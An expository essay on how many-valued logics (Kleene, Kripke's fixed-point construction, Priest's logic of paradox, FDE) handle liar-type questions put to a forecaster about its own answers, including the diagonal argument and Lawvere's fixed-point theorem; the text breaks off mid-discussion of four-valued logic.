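# Many-valued logics for predicting self-referential agents, and the limits of self-prediction

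## What happens when a forecaster is asked about its own answer

Many-valued logics have more truth values than true and false. They can be used when a forecaster has to predict its own behaviour, including the forecasts it is about to give, because some questions of this kind have no correct yes-or-no answer. The problem comes from the liar paradox, which philosophers have discussed since antiquity. It belongs partly to the theory of computation, since the forecaster may be a program, and partly to decision theory, since people act on forecasts about themselves.

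A forecaster is any system, abstract or physical, that takes questions and returns answers meant to be correct. A forecaster that must answer every question with yes or no cannot correctly answer "Will you answer no to this question?", which we will call the liar question. If it answers yes, it has not answered no, so the correct answer was no. If it answers no, it has done what the question asked about, so the correct answer was yes.

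A similar case appears in the literature on logic puzzles. In a puzzle by the logician George Boolos, one god always speaks truly, one always speaks falsely and one is random. They answer "da" or "ja", and the solver does not know which word means yes. Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, ask each god: "Are you going to answer 'ja' to this question?" If "ja" means no, the truthful god has no truthful reply. Since the gods are infallible, Rabern and Rabern conclude that his head explodes.

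The older liar paradox is about truth and doesn't involve a forecaster. Let L be the sentence "L is false". If L is true, then "L is false" is true, so L is false. If L is false, then "L is false" is true, and that sentence is L, so L is true. Anyone who holds that every sentence is true or false must therefore conclude that L is both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains.

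A forecaster that answers yes to the liar question is wrong, and a bystander can say without contradiction that the correct answer was no because the forecaster answered yes. A contradiction appears only if one also assumes that the forecaster is always right. The corresponding assumption in the liar paradox is the T-schema, the principle that a sentence A is true if and only if A. The T-schema is much harder to give up than the infallibility of a forecaster.

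### The answer equation

Let v be the answer that the forecaster gives, and let f(v) be the correct answer in the case where it gives v. The forecaster is right exactly when

v = f(v).

This is the answer equation. Its solutions are the fixed points of f, which are the answers that are still correct once the forecaster has given them. *Truth and Dependence* (Jiang, 2025) models sentences in the same way. It assigns each sentence a function that takes an assumed truth value and returns the value that follows from it by the T-schema, then classifies sentences by how many fixed points their functions have.

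With only two answers available there are four possible functions, because each of the two inputs can go to either of two outputs.

| Question | f(yes) | f(no) | Function | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will you answer yes to this question?" | yes | no | identity | yes and no |
| "Will you answer no to this question?" | no | yes | negation | none |
| "Will your answer to this question be one word long?" | yes | yes | constant yes | yes |
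| "Will your answer to this question be ten words long?" | no | no | constant no | no |

Most questions have nothing to do with the forecaster's answer. The correct answer to "Is seven a prime number?" is yes whatever the forecaster replies, so f is constant and has one fixed point. The last two rows of the table show that a question can concern the forecaster's own answer and still have the same correct answer whatever the forecaster replies. Similarly, "This sentence contains four words", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), refers to itself but is simply false.

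The question in the top row is the truth-teller question. Either answer to it is correct, and it is not obvious whether that is a defect. Jiang thinks it is, at least for sentences, and compares the T-schema to the instruction "let x be the number with x² = 4", which fails to assign a value because two numbers fit. A forecaster only has to be right, and either answer will be right. But predicting the forecaster is harder, because only its inner workings determine which answer it gives.

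The equation also covers a forecaster that must answer wrongly, such as Boolos's lying god. He needs v = not f(v), so he can answer the liar question but not the truth-teller question. Rabern and Rabern use this to identify any god in at most two questions. If his head explodes at the liar question, he is the truthful god; if it explodes at the truth-teller question, he is the liar; if he survives both, he is the random one.

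### Readers who defy the answer, and answers that are hard to find

Two other sorts of question look like the liar question and need separate treatment.

A forecaster may be asked about an agent that reads its answer. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* defines a counterpredictive device as one designed to act counter to any revealed prediction of its behaviour. If a forecaster is asked whether such a device will switch on its lamp, and the device is shown the answer, f is negation again, because a yes keeps the lamp off and a no turns it on. But here f depends on a physical process that can be interrupted. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a predictor called Alice seals her prediction of Bob's behaviour in an envelope, which Bob opens only after the prediction has come true. If Bob cannot see the answer before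 he acts, f is constant and Alice can be right. Sealing the answer does not help with the liar question, because that question is about the answer itself.

Kurt Gödel seems to have had the revealed case in mind. According to Rucker's notes, reproduced in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned of it could act to negate it. He concluded that the theory exists and that no mischievous person will ever learn it. This preserves the fixed point of the answer equation by assuming that no one who would negate the theory gets to read it.

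The two cases merge when the forecaster is also the agent. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, holds that the whole puzzle comes down to the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Dzhafarov disagrees in a review of the paper. He grants that a demon faces only a variant of the liar paradox if he tries to predict whether he himself will move in an hour and can do the opposite of whatever he predicts, but he denies that the paradox of prediction is no more than this. The distinction seems right, because Alice can hide her prediction from Bob but the demon cannot hide his from himself.

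The other lookalike is a question that is merely hard to compute. "Will this program print a 1 at its trillionth step?" has one correct answer, and nothing the forecaster replies will change it. The function f is constant and the fixed point exists; finding it takes work. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* mentions the suggestion that predicting an agent's choices might take as much computing power as the agent spends in making them, and does not make much of it. That seems fair, since an obstacle of this sort gives way to a faster computer. Some families of questions are harder still. Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017), in *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*, describe a problem as undecidable when no algorithm can always produce a correct yes-or-no answer to it, and their standard example is whether a given program will ever halt. Even there, each single program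 either halts or does not, regardless of anyone's answer. (Turing's proof that no program can answer for all of them does use a question of the liar type.)

### Self-reference without the word "this"

One might hope to be rid of liar questions by striking words such as "this" from the language. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference*, a set of lecture notes, presents a device of the philosopher W. V. Quine's that gets round any such ban by quotation. Adapted to a forecaster, it goes like this. Take the phrase "draws a no from the forecaster when it follows its own quotation", and write it out twice, the first time in quotation marks:

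> "Gets a no from the forecaster when it follows its own quotation" gets a no from the forecaster when it follows its own quotation.

According to this sentence, writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces a sentence to which the forecaster answers no. Doing so produces the sentence displayed above, word for word, so that sentence is true exactly when the forecaster answers no to it. Asking the forecaster whether it is true is therefore asking the liar question.

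Gödel carried out the same manoeuvre inside arithmetic, which has no quotation marks either. He assigned a number to every formula, so that a statement about numbers could double as a statement about formulas. Later logicians lifted the trick out of his incompleteness proof and made it a lemma in its own right; *Proof of the diagonal lemma in logic* (2020) notes that Rudolf Carnap often gets the credit for the first formal statement, in 1934. Let S be any theory that extends first-order arithmetic, and write ⌜ψ⌝ for the code number of the sentence ψ. The diagonal lemma is then:

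For every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that S proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

If φ(x) expresses some property of sentences, there is a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to the claim that ψ has that property. The full proof, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, works because putting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation, which arithmetic can describe.

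1. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x has property φ".
2. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code number. Call it k.
3. Put k into B(x), and call the resulting sentence ψ. So ψ is B(k).
4. By the definition of B, the sentence ψ holds if and only if the result of putting k into formula number k has property φ. Formula number k is B(x), and putting k into B(x) gives ψ. Hence ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝), and S can prove each of these steps.

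Suppose the forecaster is a computer program. Arithmetic can describe the running of any program, so it can express the property "the forecaster answers no to sentence number x". If φ is that property, the lemma gives a liar question worded as a question about whole numbers. A forecaster that accepts arithmetical questions therefore cannot use vocabulary to screen out liar questions.

Logicians also call this result the fixed-point lemma, a name that can lead readers to confuse two kinds of fixed point. The lemma guarantees a sentence ψ that is a fixed point of φ, up to provable equivalence. The answer equation for ψ may still have no fixed point among the answers, and it has none when φ is "the forecaster answers no to x".

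A ban on questions that refer to themselves fares no better than a ban on words. Consider two questions.

- Question 1: "Will you answer yes to question 2?"
- Question 2: "Will you answer no to question 1?"

Neither question mentions itself. Call the answers v₁ and v₂. Being right about question 1 requires v₁ = v₂, and being right about question 2 requires v₂ = not v₁, so being right about both requires v₁ = not v₁. The *Liar Paradox* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the same loop as a quarrel between siblings, in which Max calls Agnes's claim true and Agnes calls Max's claim untrue. The loop can be as long as one likes. Norton's *The Liar* builds one from 99 sentences, each stating that the next is false, with the last referring back to the first, and shows that any odd number of such sentences leads to contradiction. With an even number, the negations cancel and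 the loop has two solutions, like the truth-teller question.

Forbidding loops altogether would not be sensible either. Jiang works through a puzzle about two villagers, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. A claims that exactly one of them is truthful, and B claims that they are both of the same kind. Each statement depends on the other, but only one of the four possible combinations, in which A is truthful and B lies, is a fixed point. A rule against circular reference would exclude this question even though it has a good answer. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because whether a question is circular can depend on circumstances. "Will you answer no to the last question on today's list?" is harmless on most days but becomes a liar question when it is itself the last question on the list.

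An infinite list of questions can produce a contradiction even without a loop, as the philosopher Stephen Yablo found. Suppose that every question on an endless list reads "Will you answer no to all the later questions?", and that the forecaster is always right. If it answers yes to any question, it must answer no to every later one. But then the correct answer to the very next question is yes, because every question after that one also gets a no. So the forecaster can never answer yes. But if it always answers no, the correct answer to the first question is yes, which is again a contradiction. Each question refers only to later ones, although philosophers still dispute whether the construction is free of self-reference.

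### Never wrong, or always answering

"Correct" has so far covered two separate demands. A forecaster is never wrong if every answer it gives is correct, and it is always answering if it answers every question. It can easily meet the first demand alone by staying silent, or the second alone by saying yes to everything. Because of the liar question, no forecaster limited to yes and no can meet both, however much it knows and however fast it computes. A repair has to drop one of the demands or allow an answer other than yes and no.

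The exploding gods keep the first demand and break the second. Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in its purest form*, object that Boolos requires every god always to answer. On that reading, a god asked the liar question must either break the rules or lose his infallibility. If he stays silent, he has not answered no, so the correct answer to the liar question is no, which anyone except him can give.

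Silence also gives the questioner information, if the questioner can recognise it. Rabern and Rabern show this with a simpler puzzle, in which three gods named Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus all speak truly and the task is to identify each one. They ask god A whether at least one of these is true: (1) A is going to answer no to this question and B is Zephyr, or (2) B is Eurus. If B is Eurus, f is constant yes, and A answers yes. If B is Aeolus, f is constant no, and A answers no. If B is Zephyr, f is negation, and A's head explodes. The gods can stand in six orders, so if each question had only two outcomes, at least three questions would be needed, because two can separate only four cases. Two questions are enough when an explosion counts as a third outcome.

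A program's failure to answer is often hard to notice. Prokopenko and colleagues explain that the usual formal systems have an algorithm that correctly reports when a formula is provable but may return no answer when it is not. The algorithm is never wrong, but someone waiting for its answer cannot tell whether the search will eventually succeed or go on forever.

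## The diagonal argument, and when more truth values help

A bystander can correctly answer the liar question that the forecaster must get wrong. But the diagonal argument shows that no group of forecasters, finite or infinite, can ensure that every question about the group gets a right answer from at least one member. For any list of forecasters, the argument constructs a question that each of them gets wrong about itself.

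The diagonal argument goes back to Georg Cantor, and F. William Lawvere published a general form of it in 1969. In the 2006 reprint of *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, which includes a new commentary, Lawvere explains that he wanted to demystify the theorems of Gödel and Tarski by deriving both from very simple algebra. His version uses category theory, an abstract theory of structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates Lawvere's theorem using only sets and functions.

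### A table of forecasters

Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, each receive a description of a forecaster as input and answer a yes-or-no question about it. A's question might be "Is this forecaster more than a year old?" and B's might be different, since the argument uses only the answers.

| | Given A's description | Given B's description | Given C's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers | yes | no | no |
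| B answers | yes | no | yes |
| C answers | no | no | yes |
| Diagonal, reversed | no | yes | no |

The diagonal of the table, from top left to bottom right, shows that the forecasters answer yes, no and yes when given their own descriptions. The last row reverses these answers, so it gives the correct answers to a clear question, "Does this forecaster answer no when given its own description?" It differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third, so none of the three forecasters gives all the correct answers.

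Suppose we add a fourth forecaster, D, which gives these answers about A, B and C. The table then gains a fourth column, where D has to answer the liar question of whether D answers no when given its own description. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) points out that a larger table never helps, because each new row has to pass the test at its own diagonal entry.

For the general theorem, let T be any set of forecasters and Y any set of values that they can return. Let F(s, t) be the value that forecaster t returns when given the description of s. Let α be an operation on values, meaning a function from Y to Y; in the table above, α is negation. Define

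g(s) = α(F(s, s)).

A forecaster t represents g if F(s, t) = g(s) for every s in T. The theorem is that if α has no fixed point, no t in T represents g. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that some forecaster t₀ does represent g, so that F(s, t₀) = g(s) for every s.
2. This holds for t₀ itself, so F(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀).
3. By the definition of g, g(t₀) = α(F(t₀, t₀)).
4. So F(t₀, t₀) = α(F(t₀, t₀)), which makes F(t₀, t₀) a fixed point of α. But α has none.

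Step 4 is the answer equation v = f(v), where f is α and v is t₀'s answer about itself.

The diagonal is the simplest route through the table, but Yanofsky proves that any other route also works if it changes at least one entry in every forecaster's row. In the table above, we could reverse A's answer about B, B's answer about C and C's answer about A. The new row is yes, yes, no, which again matches none of the three. Yanofsky asks, without answering, whether self-reference plays a role in such arguments. For forecasters it seems to, because the question A gets wrong when given B's description is still about A's own answer.

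### Cantor, Tarski and Turing

In its most familiar form, Cantor's theorem is that no list S₀, S₁, S₂, … contains every set of natural numbers. Let T be the natural numbers, let F(n, m) be yes if n belongs to Sₘ and no otherwise, and let α be negation. Then g describes the set G of all numbers n that do not belong to Sₙ. If S₀ is the even numbers, S₁ the primes and S₂ the squares, then G excludes 0, because 0 is even, and contains 1 and 2, because 1 is not prime and 2 is not a square. By the theorem, G is not on the list.

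Tarski's theorem states that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Let T be the set of arithmetic formulas with one free variable, and let F(s, t) be the truth value of the sentence formed by substituting the code number of s into t. With negation as α, g(s) is true exactly when s is false of its own code number, and no formula represents g. Suppose arithmetic had a formula satisfied by exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Then the formula "substituting x into formula number x does not give a true sentence" would represent g, since arithmetic can describe the substitution. So no such formula exists. Higuchi notes that the theorem still allows a truth predicate in a stronger language, one for a restricted class of sentences, or a partial one that breaks the T-schema for some sentences.

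Turing's theorem states that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt on that input. Let T be the set of programs, and let F(s, t) be yes if program t halts when given the text of s and no if it runs forever. With negation as α, g(s) is yes exactly when s runs forever on its own text, so no program halts on exactly the texts s for which g(s) is yes. But if a program H could always predict halting, we could use it to write a program that does. Given s, the new program would run H to predict whether s halts on its own text, then halt if the prediction is no and loop forever if it is yes. This contradiction shows that H cannot exist. The physicist Charles Bennett, whom Prokopenko and colleagues quote, made the same point by noting that a universal computer that could foresee its own halting could be programmed to halt only if it foresaw that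 it would not.

The three proofs use the same argument, but each rejects a different assumption: that a list is complete, that a formula exists, or that a program exists. Yanofsky concludes that these are limitations, not real paradoxes, and that a paradox results from ignoring a limitation. This account fits the three cases well, but it fits ordinary language less well because, as he admits, ordinary language does contain statements about its own truth.

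### The theorem turned round

Lawvere first proved that if some F represents every function from T to Y, then every operation on Y has a fixed point. He remarks that the diagonal argument is just the contrapositive.

To apply this to a single forecaster, let T be a set of question templates, such as Quine's phrase from the previous section, each with a gap that takes a quotation. Let F(s, t) be the forecaster's answer to the question that results from putting the quotation of s into template t. Suppose that the language has a template t₀ which, for every s, asks for α applied to the forecaster's answer F(s, s). If the forecaster answers all of these questions correctly, then F(s, t₀) = α(F(s, s)) for every s. Putting t₀ into its own gap gives v = α(v), where v = F(t₀, t₀). So:

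A forecaster can answer every question expressible about itself only if every expressible operation on values has a fixed point.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a fixed point may exist that the forecaster cannot compute. A single bad template is enough to defeat the forecaster because, as both Yanofsky and Higuchi observe, the proof uses only one of the functions that F represents.

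There are two ways to meet the condition. The first is to restrict the questions so that t₀ is not a legitimate template. Tarski's theorem leads to this approach, since it requires statements about truth to be made in a stronger language. The second, attempted with many-valued logics, is to choose the values and operations together so that t₀ is legitimate but α always has a fixed point.

A third way around the diagonal argument is hard to find, because the proof assumes so little. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) shows that the proof needs only a way of forming pairs, and extends it to agents who have beliefs about one another's assumptions. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) assumes even less. The proof still uses one item twice, since t₀ is both the template and the thing quoted in it. Forbidding duplication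 could block the proof, but any agent that can copy a sentence can also duplicate the template.

Prokopenko and colleagues reach a similar list by comparing formal systems, Turing machines and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a local rule. They trace undecidability in all three to the ability to treat programs as data, use an unlimited medium and implement negation. Treating programs as data allows the same items to label the rows and columns of the table, and negation is the operation without a fixed point.

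### Counting the operations that have no fixed point

An extra value can give a particular operation a fixed point. One of Yanofsky's examples, a paradox about numbers that English sentences describe, uses the ten digits as values and the operation that sends i to 9 − i. This operation has no fixed point, because 4.5 is not a digit. With eleven values, 0 to 10, the corresponding operation sends i to 10 − i and leaves 5 unchanged. Similarly, negation gains a fixed point if we add a value between yes and no that negation leaves unchanged.

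But adding a value also adds operations, and some of these have no fixed point. There are nⁿ operations on n values, because each value can go to any of the n values. Of these, (n − 1)ⁿ have no fixed point, because each value must go to one of the other n − 1.

| Number of values | All operations | Without a fixed point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
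| 4 | 256 | 81 | 31.6% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,486,784,401 | 34.9% |

The share keeps rising as values are added, and *A065440*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives its limit as 1/e, or about 36.8%. This is not an estimate of how often people ask bad questions, since nobody picks questions by drawing operations at random. More importantly, the third column is zero only in the first row, where the forecaster has just one value and is safe only because it gives the same answer to every question.

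Infinitely many values don't help either. For any set with at least two values, Higuchi defines a function that maps no value to itself. Given two different values b₀ and b₁, it maps b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀. If b₀ is "no" and b₁ is "yes", the function maps each answer the forecaster might give to the correct answer to the liar question, "Will you answer no to this question?", read literally. The correct answer is yes if the forecaster answers no, and no if the forecaster answers anything else, including "undefined" or "0.5".

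Yanofsky's own three-valued example comes from the reply that the liar sentence is neither true nor false but meaningless. He rebuilds Quine's sentence so that the quoted phrase reads "yields falsehood or meaninglessness when appended to its own quotation". The operation is then:

- true goes to false
- meaningless goes to true
- false goes to true

If the sentence "This sentence is false or meaningless" is true, then it is false or meaningless. If it is false or meaningless, then what it states is the case, so it is true. The matching question for a forecaster that can answer yes, no or "undefined" is "Will you give any answer other than yes?"

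With three values, these two examples are the only bad questions whose correct answer is always a plain yes or no. An operation that has only yes or no as results and no fixed point must send yes to no and no to yes, so only its result for the third value can vary. Sending the third value to no gives the literal liar question, and sending it to yes gives Yanofsky's. Each further value doubles both the number of these operations and the number of all operations whose results are only yes or no, so the share with no fixed point stays at a quarter.

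### Restricting the operations

A repair must therefore restrict the operations as well as add values. Yanofsky concedes that plain sets are misleading here, because every set with two or more members has an operation without a fixed point. In the applications that interest him, the values have extra structure, and only functions that preserve that structure are allowed.

Higuchi gives an example of what such a restriction can achieve. The values are sets of natural numbers, and each set is also a list of instructions. A number codes an instruction of the form "if the input contains all of these numbers, output that one". In his coding, 14 means "always output 4" and 98 means "output 7 if the input contains both 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} therefore turns the input {1, 2} into {4, 7}. It can also take itself as input, and then it outputs {4} because it contains neither 1 nor 2.

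An instruction can respond to the presence of a number in the input but not to its absence, so adding numbers to the input never removes any from the output. Each number in the output also depends on only finitely many numbers in the input. Higuchi proves that every operation with these two properties has a fixed point and can be carried out by some set of instructions. Complementation, which outputs exactly the numbers missing from the input, has no fixed point, and no set of instructions can carry it out. Because the language cannot express complementation, no paradox arises, even with infinitely many values and complete self-application.

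Kleene's three-valued logic relies on order-preserving operations, which never retract output when given more input. Its third value, undefined, ranks below both yes and no, which are not ranked relative to each other. An operation α preserves this order if α(u) ranks below or equals α(v) whenever u ranks below v. Negation preserves it if it maps undefined to itself. Yanofsky's operation does not preserve it, because it maps undefined to yes and yes to no, so changing the input from undefined to yes changes the output from yes to no. Only 11 of the 27 operations on three values preserve the order. Nine of them map undefined to itself and the other two are the constants yes and no, so all 11 have a fixed point.

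When the truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1, the operations allowed are usually only the continuous ones, where a small enough change in the answer given makes only a small change in the correct answer. By Brouwer's theorem, every such operation has a fixed point. Negation becomes 1 − v, which has the fixed point 1/2. Higuchi's recipe, applied to 0 and 1, gives an operation that sends 0 to 1 and every value above 0 to 0. This operation is excluded because it jumps at 0 and so isn't continuous.

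Continuity also excludes questions with a sharp threshold, such as "Is your probability of answering yes below 1/2?" A forecaster can keep these if it may randomise its answers in borderline cases. The correct answer is yes for any probability below 1/2 and no for any above it, so no probability on either side is stable. At exactly 1/2, any mixture of yes and no is acceptable, including the even mixture that the forecaster is already giving. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to operations that may allow a range of results, guarantees the fixed point. The restriction here is that the questioner can no longer insist on a definite answer at the threshold.

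## A third value for questions that never settle

Kleene's third value comes from the theory of computation. A program may print an answer for some inputs and run forever on others. Mathematicians call the function it computes partial, because it has no value where the program never stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, Stephen Kleene used "undefined" for these missing values in work of 1938. The program cannot print this third value, because undefined means that it never prints anything. In *Many-valued logics and bottom*, a short blog post, Yang admits having thought many-valued logics were a bit of a hack for dealing with self-reference, before learning where Kleene's came from.

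### Kleene's tables

Let P be a yes-or-no question with a program that tries to answer it. To answer "not P", we run the program and reverse whatever it prints. If it never prints anything, we have nothing to reverse, so "not P" is undefined whenever P is.

We answer "P or Q" by running both programs, one step of each in turn. We can print yes as soon as either program prints yes, but we can print no only when both have printed no. For "P and Q", we can print no as soon as either prints no, but yes only when both have printed yes. These rules give the strong Kleene tables.

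| P and Q | Q is yes | Q is undefined | Q is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is yes | yes | undefined | no |
| P is undefined | undefined | undefined | no |
| P is no | no | no | no |

| P or Q | Q is yes | Q is undefined | Q is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P is undefined | yes | undefined | undefined |
| P is no | yes | undefined | no |

If we write yes as 1, undefined as ½ and no as 0, then "not" changes v to 1 − v, "and" gives the smaller of two values, and "or" gives the larger.

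The programs have to run side by side, because if we ran P's program first and waited for it to finish, an undefined P would prevent us from ever reaching Q, even when Q is yes. Kleene also had a weak version of the tables, in which one undefined part makes the whole compound undefined. Čulina (2023), in *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth*, explains that the weak tables suit sentences with a meaningless part, while the strong ones suit an unfinished investigation. If we know that S is true but haven't yet found out about T, we already know that "S or T" is true, but we don't yet know whether "S and T" is.

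The previous section ranked undefined below yes and no, and described operations that preserve this order. Kleene's tables preserve it because no program can react to the fact that another program will never stop. If we have already printed yes for a compound while P's program is still running, that answer remains correct whatever P's program prints later. In the tables, moving from the undefined row to the yes row or the no row changes only cells that contain "undefined". The same is true of the columns, so any compound built from "not", "and" and "or" also preserves the order.

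This also explains why only 11 of the 27 one-place operations preserve the order. If an order-preserving operation sends undefined to yes, its output is fixed before its input is settled, so it must send yes and no to yes as well. Likewise, one that sends undefined to no must send every input to no. An operation that sends undefined to undefined can send yes and no to any of the three values, which gives the other nine.

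### Climbing from undefined to a fixed point

A forecaster usually faces many questions, some of them about its answers to the others. An assignment gives each of the n questions one of the three values. We write a ≤ b if assignment b keeps every yes and no in a, and perhaps has more. Let F be the operation that takes an assignment and uses Kleene's tables to work out a new value for each question. Since the tables preserve the order, if a ≤ b, then F(a) ≤ F(b).

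Start with a₀, in which every question is undefined, and let a₁ = F(a₀), a₂ = F(a₁) and so on.

1. Since a₀ contains no yes or no, a₀ ≤ a₁.
2. Applying F to both sides gives a₁ ≤ a₂, then a₂ ≤ a₃, and so on. The forecaster never withdraws an answer.
3. Each question can change only once, from undefined to yes or no. With n questions, the changes must stop after at most n stages, and then aₖ = F(aₖ).
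4. Let b be any fixed point of F. Then a₀ ≤ b, so a₁ = F(a₀) ≤ F(b) = b, and repeating this gives aₖ ≤ b.

Step 3 shows that aₖ solves the answer equation for all n questions at once. Step 4 shows that aₖ is the least fixed point, so every other fixed point contains all of aₖ's answers.

This is a simple case of the order-theoretic fixed-point theorem. If there are infinitely many questions, the process may continue past every finite stage. We can pool all the answers found so far, treat the result as a new stage and carry on. Each stage that changes anything settles at least one more question, so the process ends when there are no more questions it can settle.

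### Five questions, stage by stage

Kripke's *Outline of a theory of truth* (1975) uses this kind of process to build a language that contains its own truth predicate. We can adapt the process to a forecaster by replacing "is true" with "gets a yes from the forecaster" and "is false" with "gets a no".

The forecaster keeps a yes list and a no list, both empty at the start. At each stage it works out every question using only the lists from the stage before, then adds the new answers to the lists. The answer to "Will you answer yes to X?" is yes if X is on the yes list, no if X is on the no list, and undefined if X is on neither. (Read literally, the question would get a no in this last case, because a forecaster that never answers X does not answer yes to it. That reading leads to the strengthened liar.)

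| Question | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Is 7 a prime number?" | undefined | yes | yes | yes |
| "Will you answer yes to A?" | undefined | undefined | yes | yes |
| The liar question | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| "Will you answer yes to A or to the liar question?" | undefined | undefined | yes | yes |
| The truth-teller question | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

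Question A is pure arithmetic, so the forecaster can answer it at stage 1 without consulting the lists. The second question gets its yes at stage 2, once A is on the yes list. The fourth question also gets its yes at stage 2, because "or" needs only one yes, even though the liar question is still undefined. The fourth question would stay undefined forever if it used "and" instead of "or", or if the forecaster used Kleene's weak tables.

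The forecaster can settle the liar question only if it is already on one of the lists. But a question gets onto a list only by being settled, so the liar question never settles. Neither does the truth-teller question, for the same reason. Nothing changes at stage 3, so the forecaster has reached the least fixed point. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at the least fixed point, so A and the two questions that settled at stage 2 are grounded, while the liar and truth-teller questions are not.

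The question "Will you answer yes to the question 'Will you answer yes to A?'" settles at stage 3, and each further layer of nesting adds one stage. If we put all these questions on an endless list and ask "Will you answer yes to every question on this list?", no finite stage settles the answer. The forecaster can answer only after combining the results of all the finite stages.

Unlike Tarski's approach, Kripke's construction does not require sorting the questions into levels beforehand. Tarski puts each statement about truth in a stronger language than the statements it is about. The *Liar Paradox* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kripke's objection that if two people each claim that everything the other says is true, each claim has to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible. In Kripke's construction, the result depends on what else they say. Suppose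 the first person also says that 7 is even. That statement gets a no at stage 1, the second person's claim gets a no at stage 2, and the first person's claim gets a no at stage 3. If everything else they say is true, neither claim ever gets a yes or a no, because each depends on the other.

### The truth-teller question and the other fixed points

The least fixed point leaves the truth-teller question undefined, but a forecaster that answers yes is right, and so is one that answers no. Their answers correspond to different fixed points. The logician Fitting notes that the truth-teller sentence is true in some of Kripke's fixed points, false in others and undefined in the rest, whereas the liar sentence is undefined in all of them.

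One way to reach the other fixed points is to start from a guess. In *Pointer Semantics with Forward Propagation*, Ghosh, Löwe and Saraf treat each sentence as an equation and repeatedly recalculate its value. For the liar, a guess of true becomes false, then true again, without end, and only ½ doesn't change. For the truth-teller, no guess changes, so the final value is just the initial guess.

Two forecasters at different fixed points can disagree about the truth-teller question, but they agree on everything that the least fixed point settles. This is a good reason to prefer the least fixed point, but it can leave a question undefined even when only one classical answer works. For example, the question "Will you answer either yes or no to this question?" has the answer equation v = v or not v. Yes is the only classical solution, because "v or not v" comes to yes whether v is yes or no.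 But a forecaster that starts from undefined never answers yes, because it gets "undefined or undefined" at every stage, which is still undefined.

Kripke also described a larger fixed point that includes this yes, the largest intrinsic one. A fixed point is intrinsic if none of its answers conflicts with an answer at any other fixed point. The largest intrinsic fixed point leaves out the truth-teller question, since either answer would conflict with the opposite answer at another fixed point. Čulina argues that it is the right model of truth. It is attractive for a forecaster because it includes more answers and none of them is arbitrary. But to find it, the forecaster has to compare whole sets of possible answers and cannot just work upwards from settled facts, as in Kripke's stages. Čulina also retells Kripke's idea of how someone might learn the word "true" in such stages, beginning with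 sentences that do not contain it, and that idea leads to the least fixed point.

### Other logics for the liar

Kleene's logic is one of several that block the liar argument, and they differ in which step they reject. Let L be a liar sentence, so that L and "not L" each imply the other. The argument, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes as follows.

1. Either L or not L. (This is the law of excluded middle.)
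2. Suppose L. Then not L, so we have both L and not L.
3. Suppose not L. Then L, so again we have both L and not L.
4. We get L and not L in either case, so L and not L. (This is reasoning by cases.)
5. Everything follows from a contradiction, so 7 is even. (This is called explosion.)

In strong Kleene logic, step 1 fails. If L is undefined, so is "not L", and so is "L or not L". Any compound whose parts are all undefined is itself undefined, so no form of sentence is guaranteed to be true. Even "if L then L" is undefined, because "if P then Q" here means "not P or Q". Some inferences are still valid, such as from "P and Q" to P, but the forecaster cannot say yes to a question just because of its logical form. The philosopher Hartry Field has added a better "if" to Kripke's construction, but this makes it considerably more complex.

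Graham Priest's logic of paradox uses the same three-valued tables but reads the third value as "both true and false". A sentence with this value counts as true, so L and "not L" both count as true and steps 1 to 4 go through. Step 5 fails, because "L and not L" counts as true while "7 is even" is simply false. Everyday reasoning by elimination can fail too. "L or 7 is even" and "not L" both count as true, but the conclusion we would normally draw from them, "7 is even", is false. A forecaster using this logic would print both yes and no in reply to the liar question, which the person asking may not regard as an answer. Each reply is correct because the forecaster also printed the other.

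The four-valued logic FDE, short for first-degree entailment, allows both of these outcomes. Think of a forecaster with a yes lamp and a no lamp, which it can switch on separately. Its answer is a pair (y, n), where y is 1 if the yes lamp is on and n is 1 if the no lamp is on. Negation swaps the lamps, so the liar question requires

(y, n) = (n, y).

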